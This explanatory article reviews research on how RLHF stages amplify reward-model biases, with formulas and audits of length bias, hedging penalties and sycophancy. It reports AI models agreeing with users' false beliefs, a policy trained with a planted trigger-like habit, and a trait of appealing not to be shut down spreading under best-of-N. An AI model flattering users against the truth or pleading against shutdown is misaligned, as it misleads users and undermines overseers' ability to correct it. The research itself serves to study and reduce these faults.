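# Which stages of post-training amplify reward-model biases, and how to separate their contributions

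## How a reward model's bias can reach the trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. These scores only approximate what people want, and the errors tend to be systematic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases toward overconfidence, agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, in addition to the older problem of bias toward length. Assistants trained this way often show similar faults.

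In many cases, the assistant probably learned its faults from the reward model. But the model that training starts from, the learning algorithm, the strength of the training and the way responses are sampled could each enlarge a bias, or introduce one that the reward model does not have.

### The pipeline, in order

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting pretrained model can reproduce the habits of tone and deference in that text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses to instructions, so it also picks up the habits of whoever wrote the examples. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this step used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern.

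The next stage is collecting preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the best one. If annotators favour longer or more flattering responses, the data will reflect that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn the bias and how optimisation can then amplify it.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. It is trained on the assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator picks response A over response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward model's bias is always in the score differences between responses.

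Optimisation then starts from the base policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions), which is normally the SFT model and occasionally a pretrained one. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy samples responses (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works similarly but grades each rollout against the others for the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, so a skew in the pairs reaches the policy without a separate reward model to audit.

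Sampling is the last step. A deployed model draws each response at random from a distribution, and settings such as temperature control how often it picks less likely words. A developer can also use the reward model again at this step by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, doesn't change the model's weights, but it selects for the reward model's biases much as training does.

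Recipes in 2026 are more complex. Lambert describes pipelines that train ten or more specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to match them all. These pipelines still include the stages above, but anyone who compares a model "before and after" now has to specify which training step they mean.

The same pretrained model can supply both the policy and the reward model, and its quirks may also affect the preference data. InstructGPT's reward model started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint as its base policy. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the standard pipeline the same way, with the SFT model also writing the responses that annotators compare. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a confident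 tone happens to accompany correct answers in the base model's output. The reward model learns to score confidence highly, and optimisation then reinforces it in the policy. If an experimenter swapped the pretrained model in both roles at once and the result changed, they could not tell which role had mattered.

### What optimisation aims at

A policy that maximised reward and nothing else would end up giving only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Developers prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. For a prompt x and responses y, they look for the policy π that maximises

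E_{y∼π(·|x)}[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base policy, so it is optimised less strongly for reward.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation. Require the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero, and the condition that comes out is log(π/π_base) = r/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

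π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

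A toy case shows what the formula implies for a bias. Suppose the reward model scores every response with some trait exactly one point above every response without it. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(1/β). If 10% of the base policy's responses have the trait, the optimum has it in 23% at β = 1 and in 45% at β = 0.5. If only 0.1% have it, the same reward model at the same two settings yields 0.27% and 0.73%. And if the base policy never gives a response with the trait, the rate stays at zero for any β and any reward, because a response the base policy never gives cannot be amplified. (Real rewards vary within each group, which complicates the arithmetic; *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the general condition, a covariance, for agreement with users.)

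The contributions of the reward model and the base policy multiply, so the effect of each depends on the other. A statement such as "60% of the bias comes from the reward model" therefore has no fixed meaning.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between defining a target distribution and approximating it. The reward model, the base policy and β define the target. The algorithm, the number of rollouts and the length of training determine how closely the policy approximates it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that PPO, for instance, only approximately optimises this objective. A trait can therefore grow more or less than the formula predicts, and such a discrepancy is a reason to examine the algorithm. But Korbak and colleagues concede that the theory does not explain some regularities of real training runs, such as a roughly linear relation between reward and the square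 root of the KL divergence.

### Creating, amplifying and passing on

"RLHF made the model sycophantic" can mean that RLHF created the trait, amplified it, or passed it on, and the differences matter for any attempt to fix it. A stage creates a bias if the trait was absent from its input and present in its output. It amplifies a bias if the trait was already there and became more frequent or stronger. It passes a bias on if the trait comes through at about the same rate. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that sycophancy also arises in pretrained models, that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, and that how far RLHF causes it "remains unclear".

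Claims about bias amplification can combine the effects of several training stages. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* reports, from earlier work, that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew already present in preference data. This claim covers the whole process from annotation to the finished policy, so it doesn't show how much of the growth happened when the developers fitted the reward model and how much when they optimised against it.

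Telling creation from amplification also depends on how many responses are sampled before training. If a trait appears in none of 1,000 responses, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Under the formula, a one-point reward difference and a β of 0.1 would raise that rate to more than 98%. Someone who had sampled only 1,000 responses could wrongly conclude that training had created the trait.

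A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, but the optimiser learns only from the responses it draws. *MInTRL* (2026) states formally that, with a finite number of rollouts, training behaves as though reward existed only on those responses. For most runs, a trait that occurs once in a million responses is therefore effectively one that the base policy never shows.

Most of the evidence on this comes from reasoning models, where an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward, so it applies to reward models only by analogy. Researchers who study reasoning models disagree over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do anything it could not already do. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reviews both sides and proves that, in the worst case, any post-training method may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.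 *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) takes the middle position that SFT can introduce behaviour the model would not otherwise produce, while reinforcement learning mostly reshapes existing behaviour but can sometimes go beyond it with strong exploration. There is less dispute that the starting model matters. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites findings that changing the pretraining data changes which behaviours post-training amplifies, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which training also amplified wrong answers that the base policy already favoured.

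### Measuring bias in a reward model

All of this presupposes a way to tell whether a reward model has a bias at all. Raw correlations will not do, since longer answers may score higher because they are better. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use counterfactual pairs instead. They take a sampled response and have another language model rewrite it as lightly as possible so that it gains some attribute A. The bias strength is the average difference in reward between the two versions:

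R(A) = E[ R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A) ]

Wang and colleagues call an attribute A a bias if the reward model gives the version with A a higher score on average, but a judge picks that version less than half the time. A higher score alone isn't enough, because A might be a good attribute. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong language model that compares the same pairs as a stand-in for people.

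They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using an automated search that proposes attributes, tests them and mutates the promising ones. The search ended with 17 candidates, of which 10 held up statistically for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was triple spacing between words, which the search reached after one sampled response happened to contain a typo. It moved from spelling errors to doubled words to extra spaces. On questions about politics, tripling the spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which of three models did the rewriting, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version 2% of the time. The bias depends heavily on topic, ranging from +2.4 when users want a conspiracy theory affirmed to −3.7 when they want a workplace email.

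A policy trained on this reward model probably wouldn't start tripling its spaces. None of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled had this attribute, and they say that a policy may never learn biases so far from its usual output. Another bias they list seems more worrying. When users ask for affirmation of a conspiracy theory, the reward model gives higher scores to responses that tell them their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. The reward advantage is smaller, between 0.2 and 1.1 points, but 33% of sampled responses already did this, so by the formula above this bias could grow during training.

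Wang and colleagues also give an alternative measure, the reward gap, which is the mean reward of a policy's responses that have the attribute minus the mean reward of its responses to the same prompt that lack it. They set it aside because it is hard to estimate for rare attributes. The reward gap mixes the effect of the attribute with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, so it is a poor test of what the reward model gets wrong. But optimisation acts on whole responses, including those accompanying features, so the reward gap is closer to what a policy learns from.

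### An audit of five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for known biases in five reward models. Four are recent and near the top of the leaderboards; the fifth, built on the older DeBERTa network, dates from 2023.

To test for length bias, they used grade-school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each reward model had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with the correct answer at ordinary length (171 words on average) and then with a padded version (477 words). For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and measured how much accuracy fell. For agreement, they took questions that the reward model could answer correctly, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and counted how often the model then scored the wrong answer higher.

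| Reward model | Correct answer wins, ordinary length | Correct answer wins, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Wrong answer wins when the user suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
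| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

DeBERTa has an almost pure form of the classic bias toward longer answers. It cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones at ordinary length, but it appears to improve by 34 points when the right answer is the long one. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a short wrong answer beats a long right one. Their standard leaves room for some penalty on padding, but a right answer should not lose to a wrong one just because it is verbose.

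The direction of the bias depends on the measure, though. On the broader mix of prompts in RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores still rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.37), even though it loses 25 points on the maths problems when responses are padded. Longer responses in that mix may simply be better. Still, a policy trained against this reward model could plausibly drift towards longer or shorter answers, depending on the prompts and what the base policy writes.

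The hedging penalty averages 22.6 percentage points. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models also tended to favour unhedged wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, the opposite of what a user would want. Agreement with wrong users ranges from 24% to 63%, and it varies even among the three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline but are built on different language models. Agreement was also the hardest bias to reduce. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but they could not use this method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or introducing some other drawback.

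Fein and colleagues measured these biases in reward models. They used some of the reward models to pick the best of 64 candidate responses, but they did not train a policy against any of them or examine how far models learn these biases during RLHF. They acknowledge this limitation and write that the base policy, the choice of algorithm and sampling "may also play a significant role in bias proliferation".

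## Sycophancy: when optimising a reward increases agreement with users

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, derives mathematically how training against a reward model like those in Fein's audit should affect agreement with users. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing something false that the user's message states or implies. A wrong answer that the model would have given without a hint from the user does not count.

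They treat the reward as fixed and study how the rate of agreement changes as a policy moves towards high reward. Most of what they find holds for any trait that can be measured in a response, such as length or hedging.

### The change in a trait is a covariance

Let g(x,y) measure the trait. For sycophancy, g is 1 if response y endorses the false belief in prompt x and 0 if it doesn't. The KL-regularised optimum weights each response's base-policy probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the average weight, Z = E_base[exp(r/β)]. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation. The formulas here keep β as the KL coefficient.) The average of g under the optimised policy is therefore

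E_π\*[g] = E_base[ g · exp(r/β) ] / Z

Subtract the base policy's own average, E_base[g], and put everything over Z:

E_π\*[g] − E_base[g] = ( E_base[g · exp(r/β)] − E_base[g] · E_base[exp(r/β)] ) / Z

The bracket is the definition of a covariance, so

E_π\*[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance gives the direction of the change. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy and the reward model, so in principle a developer can sample from the base policy, score the samples and predict whether a trait will increase or decrease before training. For a set of prompts, the overall change is the average of the right-hand side across them, so a large rise on a few prompts can outweigh small falls on the rest.

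When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly Cov_base(g, r)/β. For a yes-or-no trait with base rate p, that equals p(1−p) times the reward gap, divided by β. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap therefore determines whether agreement on a prompt will rise or fall.

Best-of-N has a formula of the same form, in which the change is N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than y. Only the ranking of the responses matters, not the size of the score differences. This formula describes the selection procedure exactly (except for ties for first place), whereas PPO only approximates the KL-regularised optimum.

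### Base rate, reward and pressure

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance splits into parts that one can examine separately. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses with the trait, and m₀ for the average over its responses without it. Then

p\* − p = p(1−p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀

The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the trait under the base policy. It is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never agrees, and then there is little for optimisation to shift. The difference m₁ − m₀ is the gap in what Shapira and colleagues call exponential moments, and it depends mainly on the reward model. The pressure, β, sits inside m₁, m₀ and Z, so it has no separate term. The same result is simpler in odds:

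p\*/(1−p\*) = p/(1−p) · m₁/m₀

In the earlier toy case, the reward depends only on the trait. If agreeing scores 1 point, correcting scores 0 and β = 0.5, then m₁ = e² ≈ 7.4 and m₀ = 1, so optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4 whatever the base policy.

| Base rate of agreement | After optimisation | Rise in points | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
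| 20% | 64.9% | 44.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

The reward model and β are the same in every row, so the rows differ only because the policies started at different rates. Measured in percentage points, the bias seems to have hardly affected the policy that started at 1%, but measured as a ratio of rates, it seems to have affected that policy most. An experimenter who swaps base policies should compare odds, at least as a first check, because only the odds ratio stays constant when the reward's contribution does. This holds exactly only within a single prompt, since averaging over prompts with different base rates distorts the odds ratio.

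### Strong pressure

When β is small, the mean reward gap can give the wrong direction for the change in agreement, because the exponential weights the highest scores heavily. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean reward still favours agreement by 0.95 points. From a base rate of 20%, agreement rises to 27% at β = 2 but only to 21.5% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it falls to 0.8%, because the policy strongly favours the few corrections that score 5. Conversely, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make a policy sycophantic even though corrections score better on average. An audit that reports only mean scores would miss both effects.

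At very low β the highest-scoring response can take over entirely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare two responses to one prompt. Z cancels, which leaves

log[ π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ] = log[ π_base(y₁)/π_base(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. Almost all of the probability then belongs to one answer or a small group of near-equals. Developers often blame this loss of variety ("mode collapse") on the algorithm or on insufficient exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a perfect optimiser would produce it as well, because the target itself is that narrow. (β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving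 β.)

The formula also gives the β below which a rare, higher-reward response becomes more likely than a common one. In one simulated example, the common response has a base log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, and the rare one has −5.95 and 1.0. The two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. If two responses have equal rewards, no value of β changes the ratio of their probabilities, so a base policy that gives a flattering answer 15 times as often as an equally rewarded plain one will still do so after optimisation.

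As β shrinks, the rate of a trait such as agreement therefore tends towards 100% on prompts where the top-scoring response agrees and 0% on prompts where it doesn't. A sycophancy rate of 35% after strong optimisation may come from a policy that always agrees on about a third of prompts and never on the rest. A policy that agrees about a third of the time on every prompt has a different fault but the same average over prompts.

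### How annotators' choices become a reward gap

So far the reward gap is simply given. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the preference data. Suppose annotators pick response y₁ over y₀ with probability P, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fits their choices perfectly. Then

r(y₁) − r(y₀) = log[ P/(1−P) ]

Let y₁ be an agreeing response and y₀ a correcting one. Averaging both sides over such mixed pairs from the base policy turns the left-hand side into the reward gap, which therefore equals the annotators' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction.

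Optimisation can turn annotators' mild preference for agreement into a strong one. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair where only one answer agrees with the user, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 this factor is 1.5, which matches the annotators' odds of choosing agreement. At β = 0.1 it is about 58, and a 20% base rate of agreement rises to 94%.

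But it isn't enough for agreement to win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses win 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, because a near-certain loss moves the average much more than a narrow win. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often agreement wins, if the rare losses are close enough to certain.

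Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model, for instance if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward gap can then fall short of the average log-odds by an amount that grows with the model's error on mixed pairs. If all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 3 percentage points on average, the shortfall is at most 0.33, which is nearly the whole gap in the 60% example. The paper describes a case with four responses in which the log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. Bias in the annotations is therefore good evidence of a biased reward only when it is large compared with the reward model's error.

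Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why annotators would choose agreeable answers. Such answers feel supportive, and an annotator may share the user's misconception. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they don't test this.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. Among all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. On each prompt the penalty is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the penalty is exactly 1 point, the whole of the reward's bias, and the corrected policy agrees 20% of the time, as the base policy did. The penalty therefore removes the agreement that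 optimisation added but not the agreement that came from earlier stages. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when the user only implies a belief. The result also remains theoretical, because Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty.

### Measuring the gap and testing its sign

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt they sampled 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 responses.

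Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but whether optimisation would raise sycophancy overall also depends on the size of the score gaps and on the base rates. Other reward models may vary more than these three did, since agreement with wrong users varied widely across the five that Fein and colleagues audited.

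The measured gap may also reflect differences other than agreement. The two instructions produce different styles of writing, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A reward model that penalises hedging, as most of Fein's did, could score the agreeing responses higher because they sound more assured. Some of the prompts contain no real misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

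Next, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. The test was easier to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But it does show that a gap measured on staged responses from other models carries over to responses that a policy writes on its own, which the audit needs to be of much practical use.

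The evidence from reinforcement learning is much thinner. Shapira and colleagues compared one public PPO-trained model with the SFT model it started from and found more sycophancy after PPO across the full set of prompts. They did not train the PPO model themselves or vary β. The model's name suggests that its developers used the method in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), which trains its own reward model to score each segment of a response. If so, PPO optimised a different reward from the three whose gaps Shapira and colleagues measured. The comparison shows that sycophancy increased during one training run, but it can't establish that a reward gap caused the increase or rule out a contribution from PPO itself.

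### Does optimisation only amplify?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify these biases but cannot create them, so their source must be the learned reward. This is correct for the exact optimum. If p is zero, it stays at zero, and if the reward has no covariance with the trait at any β, the trait's frequency does not change. But the proof treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any distribution over responses to it. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes the responses to others.

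Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They measured how often the model drops a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

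Blank and colleagues found no evidence that the DPO data favours agreement with users, which would have been the obvious explanation for sycophancy. According to ratings by a language model, the chosen responses agreed with the user no more than the rejected ones did (a difference of −0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Users corrected a fact in only 11 examples, about 0.004% of the dataset.

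The increase came instead from the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. By the same measure, the large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this part alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. The policy apparently learned to be more like the model that wrote the chosen responses and less like the other, even in situations barely present in the data.

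This is consistent with the covariance formula. DPO has an implicit reward, which after training must favour giving in when users object, or the behaviour would not have increased. The step from annotators' choices to the reward gap fails because the dataset contained almost no choices between agreeing with users and correcting them. An auditor who checked the preference pairs for a bias toward agreement would have passed this dataset.

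The training method also mattered. Six other algorithms that learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while plain SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. The starting model and the chosen responses were the same, so the rest of the increase must come from the rejected responses and how these algorithms use them.

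We can't assume that OLMo 3's DPO stage is typical, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open model families, including OLMo 3, on three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones.

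Some of this is a ceiling effect. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, DPO raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which is a modest gain in points but doubles the odds. A ceiling can't explain Yang and colleagues' result, though. When users argued against OLMo 3's correct answers, they found that DPO raised the rate of giving in only from 60.5% to 63.8%. If the odds had grown as much as they did in Blank and colleagues' test, the new rate would have been about 84%. The two tests use different questions and different kinds of objection. Blank's users mostly just object or cite an authority, while Yang's rebuttals escalate to justifications and citations. Apparently DPO made this model much more likely to give in to a bare objection but only slightly more likely to give in to an argument.

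Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the preference-training stage itself is not the main cause. Language models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so a reward model's bias could enter during fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they cannot trace this. Their most puzzling result is that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points after the preference stage, during its final round of reinforcement learning. That round relies on verifiable rewards, and it is not obvious why rewarding correct answers would increase agreement with users' politics.

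Whether any training stage creates sycophancy, rather than amplifying it, depends on the type of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five open model lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger known to be unreliable. But pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every post-trained model gave in more often than its pretrained parent. Yao and colleagues conclude that giving in to this pushback "cannot be called an amplification" of something pretrained models do.

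In Tülu 3 the behaviour was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. This is compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, because SFT maximises no reward and the theory covers only what happens after SFT. It may still be too strong to say that SFT created the behaviour. For this bare objection, Yao and colleagues report only how often the model's top-ranked answer changed, so a pretrained model that gave a 30% probability to changing its answer would count as not changing it. Comparing those probabilities before and after SFT would show whether SFT introduced the behaviour or raised it from a low base rate.

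## A keyword bias that starts in the base policy

A reward gap depends on the base policy as well as the reward model, because the base policy writes the responses that the reward model scores. If the policy's better answers share an irrelevant habit, selecting for better answers also selects for the habit. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) deliberately trained a model to have such a habit, which was mentioning "AI", and tracked it through preference labelling, reward modelling and optimisation. The title refers to a model influencing the data that developers use to align it, which doesn't require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it.

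### Planting the habit

Hahm and colleagues started from the open model Qwen2.5-7B and took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of requests to an assistant. For prompts containing "can you", another language model wrote two kinds of answer. The good answers were accurate and safe, and mentioned AI in every sentence after the first. The bad answers never mentioned AI and told the user to do something harmful, without any warning.

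They then fine-tuned Qwen in two stages. In the first, it learned to give the good answers when a prompt contained "can you" and bad answers otherwise. In the second, it learned to give good and bad answers equally often when the phrase was present. The phrase works like the trigger in a backdoor attack, where a model misbehaves only on a cue, but this trigger is common and appears in about 20% of HH-RLHF prompts.

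The finished policy mentioned AI in 42.4% of responses to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of responses to other prompts. The second figure is close to normal, since models that Hahm and colleagues trained without the habit mentioned AI 10–11% of the time.

### From four samples to a biased reward model

The policy next generated four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. Only the chosen response mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. So when just one response in a pair mentioned AI, it was the chosen one 99.7% of the time.

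When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of cases, so it does not favor the keyword itself. Human annotators made much the same choices as GPT-4.1 on the policy's responses, with only the best response mentioning AI in 36.05% of cases and only the worst in 1.31%. Both judges were choosing on quality, and the better responses mentioned AI more often.

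Choosing the response that the judge ranks highest out of four is best-of-4 sampling with the judge as the reward. The keyword appears in 44% of the chosen responses but only about 19% of the policy's responses overall, so amplification began before there was a reward model.

A preference label records which response won but not why, so these pairs give a reward model little basis for separating the keyword from quality. To test the reward model, Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,000 matched pairs of responses meant to differ only in the keyword. The reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs, with a mean of 5.84 against 5.23 for the version without it. Neither the judge nor, as far as we can tell, the human annotators had this bias.

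Optimisation then amplified the bias. On 500 test prompts, the share of responses mentioning AI rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. GPT-4.1 also increasingly preferred the new responses to the original policy's, so a developer who tracked only quality would have judged the run a success.

The keyword is harmless, but the same method worked with nine other traits, including promoting Tesla or Nike, spreading militarist propaganda and appealing not to be shut down. All nine became more common under best-of-N.

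### Reward models that dislike the keyword

As a possible remedy, Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that were not trained on the contaminated pairs: Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. All four do well on the RewardBench leaderboard, and on the matched pairs they scored the response without the keyword higher. But when they were used to select among the policy's own responses, the keyword still became more common as N grew.

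The table below compares the mean rewards Hahm and colleagues report for the two sets of responses. Each reward model has its own scale, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

| Reward model | Version with "AI" wins, matched pairs | Reward with "AI" minus without, matched pairs | Reward with "AI" minus without, policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
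| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The signs flip because the two comparisons measure different things. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward is

r = a·g + b·q

where g is 1 if the response mentions AI and 0 if it doesn't, q is its quality, and b is positive. The coefficient a is the keyword's own reward: the change in score from adding the keyword and altering nothing else. The reward gap on the policy's responses is

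a + b · ( mean q with the keyword − mean q without it )

Matched pairs hold q fixed, so they measure a alone. Optimisation responds to the whole expression. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows, the sign of the reward gap decides whether a trait rises under weak optimisation, and here the quality term easily outweighs a negative a. For Skywork-Reward, it would have to be worth about 36 points to turn −4.5 into +31. (This is a rough estimate, since the two figures come from different responses, and the averages for the policy's own responses pool easy and hard prompts.)

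A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded, or even while being penalized, because it occurs alongside something the reward model scores highly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and observe it under GRPO as well.

Even in the reward model trained on the contaminated pairs, the keyword itself accounted for only 0.61 points of the 8.48-point gap, so removing that bias completely would have left most of the gap.

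A matched-pair audit like Wang's would have correctly found no bias towards the keyword in any of the four public reward models, but anyone who used that result to predict the outcome of training would have been wrong.

Matched pairs are also hard to write. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that language models make unrequested changes, such as fixing typos, when they rewrite a response. They therefore rewrite the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites, so that both contain the same incidental changes. Hahm's pairs are not corrected this way. Forcing "AI" into an answer about cooking probably makes it worse in other ways, so some of the measured penalty may be for clumsy writing.

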